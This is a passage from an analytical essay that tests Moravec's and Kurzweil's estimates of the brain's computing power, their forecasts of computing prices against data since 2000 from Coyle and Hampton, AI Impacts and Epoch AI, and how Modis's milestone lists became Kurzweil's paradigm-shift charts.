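| *Robot* (1999) | retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

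Carlsmith's survey of earlier work credits *Mind Children* with 10^14, but Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, gives ten trillion (10^13) and cites *Mind Children* for it. Even 10^13 is hard to reproduce. The 1998 paper's counts of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a ratio of 1,000 and a result of only 10^12.

Between the two books, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold, yet his expected date stayed at about 2030. He explained that price data from the 1990s had shown computing costs falling faster than before. The date looks more stable than the estimates behind it because these two large revisions happened to cancel out.

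### Does the program have to imitate neurons?

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each neuron. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a draft chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumed very efficient programs that do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons without copying each one. Kurzweil's 10^16 likewise assumes that programs need to reproduce only what each brain region does, while his 10^19 covers the behaviour of single neurons.

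The journal that published Moravec's paper also printed comments from seven readers, including the economist Robin Hanson (*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, 1998). Another, Paul Hughes, objected that microtubules, part of a cell's internal skeleton, might also compute, which would raise Moravec's estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his estimate started from what the whole retina does, so it already included any mechanism inside the retina's cells. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, saw no evidence that microtubules compute and pointed out that they occur in every cell with a nucleus.

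Moravec's reply holds only if the retina does nothing but detect edges and motion, and he allowed that the retina might produce "results no one yet suspects". Carlsmith gives the method less weight partly because the retina may do more than this. Some recent neural networks that predict the activity of retinal cells need far more computing than Moravec's 100 instructions per detection, but Carlsmith considers them weak evidence for a higher figure.

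Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. It is thin and flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Sandberg also preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his estimate that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina gives 10^12 to 10^13, which is less than Moravec's 10^14.

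Sandberg's alternative calculation gave a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, the same as Kurzweil's figure.

Moravec defended the use of volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximise useful computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. He admitted not knowing whether the retina was more or less efficient than average. Its importance to survival might have made it unusually efficient, but its need to be thin and transparent might have made it less so. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't determine the answer to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

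### How much computing would be enough?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most is a more careful version of Kurzweil's count. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows one FLOP (floating-point operation) per signal for a simple estimate and 100 for a generous one, to cover more of the synapse's behaviour and some forms of learning. The result is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

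Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount of computation. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons is modelled as a very simple artificial unit that takes 100 FLOP/s, the total is 10^13 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, which brings the total to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, and gives a less than 10 percent chance that they require more than 10^21. He stresses that there is no consensus in neuroscience, and that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures. Many published estimates fall between 10^12 and 10^17, but most multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so their agreement is little evidence that the method is sound. At a 2007 workshop on emulating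 whole brains, participants favoured a level of detail that would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

He also avoids calling any number the brain's "equivalent". He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. With some work, a builder could find a number of bricks that would be enough, but the steel bridge doesn't show how few would do, and no single number of bricks is equivalent to it. A horizontal line on a computing chart presents one number from a wide range as if it were a property of the brain.

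### What an error costs in years

Kurzweil's fitted formula converts each estimate of the brain's speed into the year when $1,000 should buy that speed. The last column below instead assumes tenfold growth every eight years, a doubling time of 2.4 years, starting from 10^14 in 2017. The table treats instructions, calculations and FLOPs as equal, which is only a rough approximation.

| Brain figure | Who used it | Kurzweil's formula | Tenfold every eight years |
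|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | 2017 | 2017 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, "more likely than not" enough | 2020 | 2025 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2023 | 2033 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of main range | 2026 | 2041 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, detailed neurons | 2031 | 2057 |

Underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of 100,000 delays the predicted date by about 15 years on the formula and 40 years at the slower rate in the last column. That factor is five orders of magnitude, and each order takes about three years on the formula and eight at the slower rate.

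Kurzweil wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude move the date by only a few years. That holds only if growth is as fast as he projected, and his projections were inconsistent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, but that the formula in his book's appendix reaches that level in 2026.

The price chosen affects the predicted date as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power does. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, and he expected the same amount to cost one cent in 2037. In 2001 he predicted that supercomputers would reach that level by 2010. These dates span 27 years, though all use the same estimate of the brain.

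### Flies, guppies and mice

Kurzweil's chart for the twenty-first century has labels for one insect brain, one mouse brain, one human brain and all human brains. Moravec drew a similar chart, with log axes for speed and memory, and rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate their behaviour. Such labels make it look as if machines are repeating the course of evolution. If computers have passed the insect and are approaching the mouse, a human seems only a few more equal steps away.

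The lower labels are no more reliable than the human one. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) described 1 MIPS as insect brainpower, while his paper matched a robot with 100 MIPS to a housefly. He calculated the fly's rating from its 100,000 neurons, at 1,000 instructions per second each, although he had scaled the human brain by volume. In 1991 he wrote that a billion operations per second would give a robot roughly the brainpower of a reptile. By 2004, after raising his figure for the brain, he matched the same speed to a guppy.

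A computer that passes an animal's label on the chart doesn't necessarily have the animal's abilities. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, which by Moravec's conversion need 0.3 MIPS, less than a PDP-10 provided in the 1970s. Biologists have had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers didn't know enough about what the worm's neurons do; computing speed was not the obstacle.

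Moravec meant the comparison partly as a research plan. In *The Universal Robot* he expected robots as competent as reptiles in 2000–2010, robots that learn like small mammals in the following decade, monkey-like robots that simulate their surroundings in the 2020s, and robots that reason like humans in the 2030s. He thought engineers could follow evolution's path in small, useful steps. This assumes that machines will gain abilities in the same order as animals did, but Moravec emphasised that computers had not followed that order. They already played chess at grandmaster level while robots struggled to find and move the pieces.

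### Hardware without software or training

Moravec's 1976 essay asked for a millionfold increase in processing power. John McCarthy replied the same year in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times more processing power. But he conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

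Duch made a similar point in 1998 about the Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese computing programme. Its promoters had advertised how many logical inferences their machines would make per second, but he thought little had come of it. He said that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than ours, he wrote, while AI researchers had worked with computers that were a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that adequate hardware is necessary, but it doesn't show that adequate software will soon follow.

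Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not sufficient. In his 2006 reply, he predicted that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. He argued that the task is manageable because the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain. The genome limits how much information evolution supplied, but an adult brain also contains what its owner has learned. A short description of how to grow a brain may also be very hard to turn into a working program.

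Machine learning makes the objection more precise, because training a system takes much more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies images. It needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. A line at the brain's speed marks the hardware needed to run a finished system, but leaves out the computing needed to create it. For the same reason, Carlsmith warns that his estimates don't imply brain-level AI soon, even though computers in 2020 could already reach the figures he found most plausible.

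Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he expected manufacturers to train programs on central computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in robots and then copy the results into every robot. That training would need far more hardware than the $1,000 machine on his chart, but manufacturers could spread the cost over many copies.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

Moravec's main reason for expecting software to keep up with hardware was the history of AI. By his account, budgets for research machines fell as fast as computing prices between 1960 and 1990, so AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

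Hanson asked whose computer this argument was about. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the best machine available to anyone in the field, Moravec had to show that the best machines had also not become more powerful. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

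Moravec had tried a machine with 4,096 processors, but his robot program never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, and the workstation on his desk already provided 20. He calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, progress would still be faster than before.

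Moravec then sketched a model in which full AI needs 100 million MIPS, a workstation starts at 100 MIPS and computing costs halve every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power in year 20, and ten with supercomputers in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since discovery depends partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

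This was a significant concession, because it made progress depend on the number of researchers as well as their machines. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked an equation for how many successful trials a given mix of people and machines would produce. He noted that if adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

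Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, vision and speech recognition had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected computing speed to limit them. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and Moravec had given no evidence that faster machines would help as much there. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as vast stores of knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on how machines would acquire that knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would matter in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power was the limiting factor at the time.

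Another commentator, David Villa, asked why anyone should wait for a $1,000 machine. He argued that if $20 million could buy a computer close to human level, it would be worth spending just to prove the point, and that slightly more might buy a machine able to improve itself. Moravec answered that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people saw a need for AI or believed it would pay off. His date for human-level machines thus depended on how much investors would spend, as well as on the brain's speed and the price of chips.

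## What computing prices did after the charts were published

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines, so prices since 2000 can be used to test it. He and Moravec both forecast when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted about 2019. His 2001 essay moved the date to 2023, and his 2005 book kept it there, though a timeline of his predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche has $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. Moravec, whose figure for the brain was a hundred times lower, predicted the 2020s in 1998 and about 2030 in 1999. By 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts noticed the change and attributed it to his belief that cost reductions had slowed since 1990.

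### Growth after 2005

For decades, the power a transistor used fell in proportion to its area, so engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without making it run hotter. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004, just before *The Singularity Is Near* came out. Clock speeds stalled, and chip makers began to put several processors on each chip, which speeds up only work that can be split among them.

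Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work on computing prices to 2022 by matching processors' scores on a standard set of test programs with their release prices. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and about every 21 years from 2015 to 2022. (Their tables give annual rates as base-10 logarithms with a percent sign, so an entry of 19.5 means that costs fell by 36 percent a year.) The 21-year figure probably overstates the slowdown, because the period includes the pandemic's chip shortages and because performance became more expensive on one of the four benchmarks, which tests single tasks in floating-point arithmetic. Without that benchmark, the doubling time is about eight years.

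These are the general-purpose processors that the original charts tracked. Nordhaus's averages for 2001 came to about 1.8 billion instructions per second for $1,000. Coyle and Hampton's rates imply sixty-fold growth since then, which gives roughly 10^11 in 2022. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^15 for that year, more than four orders of magnitude higher. Combining the two sources is crude, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

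Graphics processing units (GPUs) did much better. They carry out thousands of simple operations at once, originally to draw images for games and since about 2010 increasingly to train neural networks. *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2017) found that GPUs provided the cheapest computing on sale. Launch prices and peak speeds listed on Wikipedia suggested that computing per dollar improved tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Archived lists of the best-value cards from the testing company PassMark gave a tenfold improvement every 12 years between about 2011 and 2017. A tenfold improvement had taken about four years over the previous quarter of a century.

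The researchers had some doubts about their own numbers. Sources disagreed, benchmarks changed without notice, and they found most errors by investigating implausible results, a method that tends to miss errors that look plausible. Grace (2017) pointed out that long charts hide this problem. On a chart spanning fifteen orders of magnitude, a point can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and barely change the trend, though an error of only half an order of magnitude can equal several years of progress. She also noticed that GPUs were often much cheaper than older trends predicted, even though they were improving more slowly. This could mean that prices fell quickly between the data sets, or that the unit conversions were bad.

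The research group Epoch AI later assembled a larger sample of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that their peak speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For cards used in machine learning research it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspects that this was because laboratories had started buying better cards. For the cards with the best speed per dollar in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years. That is a tenfold improvement in just under ten years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range.

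A newer series from Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them, in constant dollars, so chips that buyers spent more on count for more. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data that include one such change are weak evidence of a trend, and the 90 percent interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years.

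| Source | Hardware and period | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | $1,000 of computing, 2005–2023 | 1.0 |
| Coyle and Hampton | general-purpose processors, 2005–2015 | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton | general-purpose processors, 2015–2022 | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–2015 | 2.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–2022 | 3.7 |
| AI Impacts | cheapest GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 |
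| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

Kurzweil's most distinctive claim about prices was that the doubling time would keep shrinking, to less than a year by 2023. Every measured doubling time in the table is longer than that. Only the faster improvement in AI chips after mid-2024, roughly a doubling each year, came close to the pace his formula predicted, and it covers just the last year and a half of Epoch AI's data.

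### What $1,000 buys

The level of the curve matters as much as its slope, since a new kind of chip can bring a sudden jump in performance. The formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and 10^17 in 2026. Comparing real chips with these figures requires choosing the precision of the arithmetic. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Circuits for 8-bit arithmetic are much smaller, so a chip can hold more of them.

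AMD's RX 7600, a gaming card launched in 2023 at $270, peaks at about 21.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched at $1,600, reaches 83 trillion at 32 bits and 661 trillion at 8 bits in its special units for multiplying matrices. For the later AI chips, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the width of the numbers in bits, so dividing its figure by eight gives 8-bit operations per second.

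| What $1,000 buys | Operations per second | Formula is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| RX 7600 in 2023, 32-bit | 8 × 10^13 | 130 |
| RTX 4090 in 2023, 8-bit | 4 × 10^14 | 25 |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 600 |
| Google's TPU v6e, end of 2025, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 240 |

All four figures are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach, and they leave out the cost of the rest of the computer. The TPU v6e, the best value in Epoch AI's data, also looks better partly because of how it was priced. Google did not sell the chip, so Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which excludes the profit margin an outside buyer would pay. Inflation has the opposite effect, since $1,000 bought more in 2000 than it does now, but it changes the comparison by less than a factor of two.

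Kurzweil's price forecast therefore failed on the terms he gave in 2005. The average AI chip at the end of 2025 delivered the performance per dollar that he had predicted for 2017. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 8-bit operations per second in about 2035. The date is about 2040 if the projection starts from the RX 7600 and uses the slower 32-bit trend.

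Moravec's forecast did better. In 2015 Grace found that AI Impacts' estimate of current prices was within about a factor of three of Moravec's extended curve. By 2023, $1,000 bought nearly 10^14 32-bit operations per second, his figure for the brain. That fits both his original range and his later date of 2030. However, he meant ordinary instructions, and $1,000 spent on general-purpose processors still buys only about a thousandth of that figure. His forecast succeeded because demand for computer games funded the development of graphics chips.

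### Kurzweil's own update

Kurzweil published a new version of the chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). It plots the best machine of each date from 1939 to 2023, and its vertical axis measures calculations per second for one dollar instead of $1,000. The newest point is a Google chip at 130 billion calculations per second for one dollar, according to an interview he gave for Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. That is 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of the old formula's value for 2023.

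Kurzweil writes in the book that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His formula predicted growth of about 220,000 times, which accounts for a factor of 20 in the shortfall. The remaining factor of four comes from the starting point, since the new chart implies a lower value for 2005 than the formula did. Growth of 11,200 times in 18 years means a doubling every 16 months, the rate he gives. That is faster than any of the independent estimates in the table above, but slower than his formula predicted.

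Kurzweil now also describes the shape of the trend differently. In the book he calls it "a roughly straight line" on a log scale, and on Science Friday he called it "absolutely" straight. The upward bend he described in 2001 and 2005 is gone, leaving a plain exponential. The new chart omits the adding machines and tabulators from before 1939, which provided much of the evidence for a bend. Kurzweil notes under the chart that approximate figures for older devices extend the trend back to the 1880s.

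The forecast for 2023 looks successful in the new book because Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second. In 2023, $1,000 did buy 10^14. But according to the formula, it should have bought that much in 2017, so the hardware was six years late by this standard as well.

*Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the book, notes that the last two points are Google TPUs (tensor processing units), which customers could rent but not own. Someone had to convert rent into a purchase price to put them on the chart. The reviewer also fitted a line through most of the series and got a doubling every 18.4 months, with a flat stretch from 1978 to 1988. Kurzweil told Bessemer that the rate had been the same every year for 80 years, but neither the flat decade nor the faster growth since 2005 supports that.

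### Is an 8-bit operation still a calculation?

The long curve can reasonably be defended because most of the studies above follow only one kind of chip. Kurzweil expected each kind of hardware to slow down before another replaced it. A researcher who measured only vacuum tubes in the 1950s would have missed the transistor, and studies that measure only GPUs may similarly be recording the end of one S-curve.

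The investor Steve Jurvetson takes this view in *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024). His version of the chart runs from mechanical devices through Intel's processors and then GPUs to chips designed only for neural networks. He treats Nvidia's Hopper generation as transitional because Nvidia optimised it for 8-bit arithmetic. Everything Intel made in the previous 15 years lies below the line. Jurvetson advises businesses to assume the trend will continue for another 20 years.

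Jurvetson's chart covers a 10^21-fold improvement over 128 years. That is 70 doublings, or one every 1.8 years on average, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. His defence holds up well as a claim about the average. But the chart doesn't support a doubling time below one year, and because it includes only record-holders, it can't show how typical computing has developed. Its top right dot is a prediction for 2026 of what an analogue chip from Mythic would achieve if the company moved to a newer manufacturing process.

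The objection is that the newest dots measure a different kind of calculation from the older ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic for all its chips and notes that AI training now typically uses faster, less precise calculations. A chart that switches to the lower precision shows the switch as progress. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, after adjusting for bit width. Without that adjustment, comparing 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the GB300 gives a figure of nearly 150.

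In a transcript of his 2024 TED talk published by The Singju Post, Kurzweil adds a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second. If this is a Blackwell chip and the figure is per dollar, like his other points, Epoch AI's data give only about 135 billion at 8 bits. He probably reached half a trillion by counting 4-bit operations and including the doubling that Nvidia advertises for networks in which half the connections are set to zero.

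Estimates differ on how much the choice of precision affects the trend. Epoch AI tabulates Asya Bergal's 2019 estimates, in which GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Epoch AI found almost no difference between 32 and 16 bits in its larger sample, and thought Bergal's 1.8-year estimate unreliable because it rested on nine data points.

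Neural networks benefit from low-precision arithmetic because they add up thousands of products at each step, and small rounding errors have little effect on the total. Kurzweil's 2001 essay announced the switch to neural-network operations in advance, but he expected it to bring a gain of at least 100 times. On the RTX 4090, 8-bit arithmetic is eight times as fast as 32-bit. Even if we count the operations he asked for in the form most favourable to him, $1,000 still falls well short of 10^16.

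The gain from using fewer bits is also limited. Moving from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Any further improvement has to come from another source, so lower precision is a poor reason to extend the line by decades.

### The price forecast and the AI forecast

Kurzweil's best-known date has held up far better than his price predictions. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. He has kept that date ever since. AI experts in a 2018 survey he cites expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which Kurzweil joked put him "in the slow-timelines camp".

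If the date of AI had depended on the price curve, hardware that ran a decade late should have delayed AI by about a decade. Kurzweil can avoid this conclusion by saying that the brain needs only 10^14 calculations per second, which is a defensible estimate. But if a lower estimate for the brain can offset a hundredfold error in price, the curve adds little precision to the predicted date.

His recent explanation of the date has the same weakness. On Science Friday he said he had expected the chart to reach his figure for human-level performance, a trillion calculations per second, in 2029. On his chart, $1,000 buys that much computing by about 2014. The date comes close to 2029, at around 2027, only if that much computing has to cost a single dollar, a requirement with no obvious connection to intelligence.

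Grace had questioned the $1,000 threshold in 2015. If a machine could replace someone paid $50 an hour and ran day and night for three years, it would be worth about $1 million. On that reasoning, human-level hardware should matter about a decade before home computers have it. Moravec had argued that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars this way, because it would be "wasted doing what any human can do". Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Grace also calculated that suitable hardware cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Human-level robots had not arrived, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or cheap hardware was not enough to produce them.

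Capable systems came from machines at the high end of the price range. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, such as the one xAI built in 2024, cost about $2.8 billion at Epoch AI's price for that year. Kurzweil's example of modern computing power, a Google Cloud A3 system that performs 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, would cost $200 million at the best price on his chart. Developers can justify spending this much because they train a model once and then sell its services to millions of people.

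Most of the recent growth in AI computing power came from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same period. The computing power sold each quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and spending accounts for three quarters of that growth on a log scale. Kurzweil's model included total spending, but he took his dates from a chart of how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

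The software also developed differently than Kurzweil had forecast. AI Impacts reports that he relied on exponential growth in brain-scan resolution to deliver it on time. Developers instead trained large networks on text and other data. When Bessemer asked him in 2024 what human-level AI still lacked, Kurzweil named data, which his chart does not measure: "I think we have the calculations. We don't have the data."

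The fall in prices still mattered. At 2005 prices, a $2.8 billion cluster would have cost about $30 trillion, based on Kurzweil's figure of an 11,200-fold fall, and nobody could have built it. He was right that cheap computing would make new kinds of AI possible, and right to keep saying so when most experts expected a much longer wait. But the year it happened depended on how much companies would spend and what they learned to do with the machines, which a chart of how much computing $1,000 buys doesn't show.

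## How history was turned into a plot of paradigm shifts

The milestone plot starts from a list of events that somebody considers important. Importance has no unit, unlike the speed and price of the machines in the computing chart, which other people can check. Nearly all the judgement goes into choosing and dating the events, and drawing the chart then only requires subtracting dates.

### Plotting five events by hand

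Each dot shows an event's age (horizontal) and the time until the next event on the list (vertical). *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reprints the dates behind one of Kurzweil's charts, and the table gives both values for five of the events.

| Event | Years before 2000 | Next event on the list | Gap in years | Horizontal and vertical position, in powers of ten |
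|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | first cells with a nucleus | 2 billion | 9.6 and 9.3 |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 5.1 million | first stone tools | 2.9 million | 6.7 and 6.5 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | wheel and writing | 6,093 | 4.0 and 3.8 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | modern physics, radio, cars | 125 | 2.4 and 2.1 |
| DNA structure, transistor | 50 | Internet | 45 | 1.7 and 1.7 |

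Four billion is about 10^9.6 and two billion is about 10^9.3, so the origin of life is plotted at 9.6 on the horizontal axis and 9.3 on the vertical. The horizontal values decrease from left to right, towards the present. Between the first dot and the last, the horizontal value falls by 7.9 powers of ten and the vertical value by 7.6, so the dots form a diagonal of nearly 45 degrees. In the first four rows, the next event comes when 50 to 57 percent of the time to the present has passed, so the dots fall close to a straight line.

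No dot can lie above the diagonal where gap and age are equal, because the next event has already happened. The Internet has no dot because it is the latest event on this list.

Adding an event splits one gap into two. The same list has rock art at 35,800 years ago, techniques for starting fire at 19,200 and agriculture at 11,000, so the gap after rock art is 16,600 years. Without the fire-starting entry, that gap would be 24,800 years and the chart would have one dot fewer. But the dot for rock art would rise by less than a fifth of a division, which is hard to see on a chart that spans about ten divisions.

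### Kurzweil's four plots

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil described the pattern mostly in words. The first technological steps, such as sharp edges, fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts was currently doubling every decade, and added that the acceleration was itself increasing. The doubling rate can only describe the recent past. His later chart has a gap of 14 years after the personal computer, and if the rate had doubled every decade for the previous century, the gaps at the start of that century would have been about 14,000 years long.

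*The Singularity Is Near* has four versions of the plot. The first, "Countdown to Singularity", shows Kurzweil's list of 22 events. Seven are successively narrower biological groups that include us, from mammals to *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Some dots combine several inventions, such as "telephone, electricity, radio". Korotayev found the source of this list obscure and chose not to analyse it, although the book's website has source notes for the chart. These cite geological papers on the oldest traces of life, including a 1999 study of carbon particles in rocks from Greenland. Such papers support the date of an event but not its inclusion in the list.

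The second plot shows the same events with the years before the present on a linear scale and the gaps between events still on a log scale. If the horizontal axis is ten centimetres wide and covers four billion years, everything since the human and chimpanzee lines split fits into the last eighth of a millimetre. Kurzweil noted that this version shows the acceleration more dramatically but hides the details.

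Kurzweil used the third plot to address the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the line. It overlays 15 lists of events, most of them from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The dots form a broad band instead of a thin line. Kurzweil attributed the width to disagreements about dates and about what to include, and concluded that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". The fourth plot, "Canonical Milestones", merges events from different lists into a single series. He thought this removed the noise and revealed the same progression.

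All 15 lists can be traced to Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting consultancy in Geneva. Modis had gathered twelve of them and written two himself. The remaining list is a set of 13 "critical transitions" by Richard Coren, which Modis analysed in an appendix after a reviewer pointed it out. The list that Kurzweil labels "Modis 2003" is probably the merged series, which Modis published in a magazine essay that year, and which would make it a digest of most of the other lists.

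### How Modis collected 302 dates

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) asked whether a single law had governed change since the Big Bang. He called this a bold hypothesis and said it occurred to him when he first looked at an early list of milestones. His first data set was 20 events from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that his choice of events might be biased, so he searched for timelines by other authors and kept twelve.

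These authors had different aims. Modis asked the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, which 25 milestones in the evolution of the universe were the most significant. Only Boyer's list and Modis's own answer that question. Three of the others cover only primates or human ancestors. One of these, adapted from the book *From Lucy to Language*, is just a list of 14 species or possible species, from *Ardipithecus ramidus* to *Homo sapiens*.

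Sagan's list shows how much a format can affect the spacing of events. His "Cosmic Calendar" compresses the history of the universe into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475. The last eleven entries are 400 to 500 years apart, or about one per second on the calendar. The fourteen entries from the start of the Cambrian to the first large-brained primates are about 40 million years apart, or about one per day. Modis suspected that Sagan had been filling time slots rather than recording when major events occurred. On a milestone plot, each group forms a level row of dots that shows no acceleration.

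Modis also had to supply the precise years for Sagan's list, the museum's and Boyer's. Where authors gave their own dates, they often disagreed. The lists date the control of fire anywhere from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. One puts the invention of writing at 40,000 years ago, while others put it at 5,000.

Modis gave two reasons for adding a thirteenth list of his own. He felt that his research had prepared him to compile a complete and defensible one, and he needed data on the twentieth century. Among the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered that century, in its last entry. The milestones at 50 years ago (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik) and at 5 years ago (the Internet and the human genome) therefore come from Modis alone, and the last two dots on Kurzweil's canonical chart depend on them. The shortest gaps between milestones, which matter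 most to anyone who thinks history is about to converge, have the least outside support.

### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Modis combined the lists by counting how many dates fell into each of a series of time intervals. He reported 302 dates, although the lists in his appendix add up to 283. After trying intervals of various sizes on ordinary time scales, he settled on intervals that widen logarithmically into the past. An interval in recent centuries might cover a few hundred years, while one for early life covers hundreds of millions. He chose the widths so that each interval contained one cluster of dates, and he used the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone.

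This gave 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang, and 27 gaps. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way. From there to the 1950 milestone, each milestone is on average about 2.15 times as old as the next. Modis argued that his buckets were not arbitrary because they followed clusters in the data. But buckets that widen in proportion to their age favour milestones spaced this way, so the merged series is not a neutral summary of the lists.

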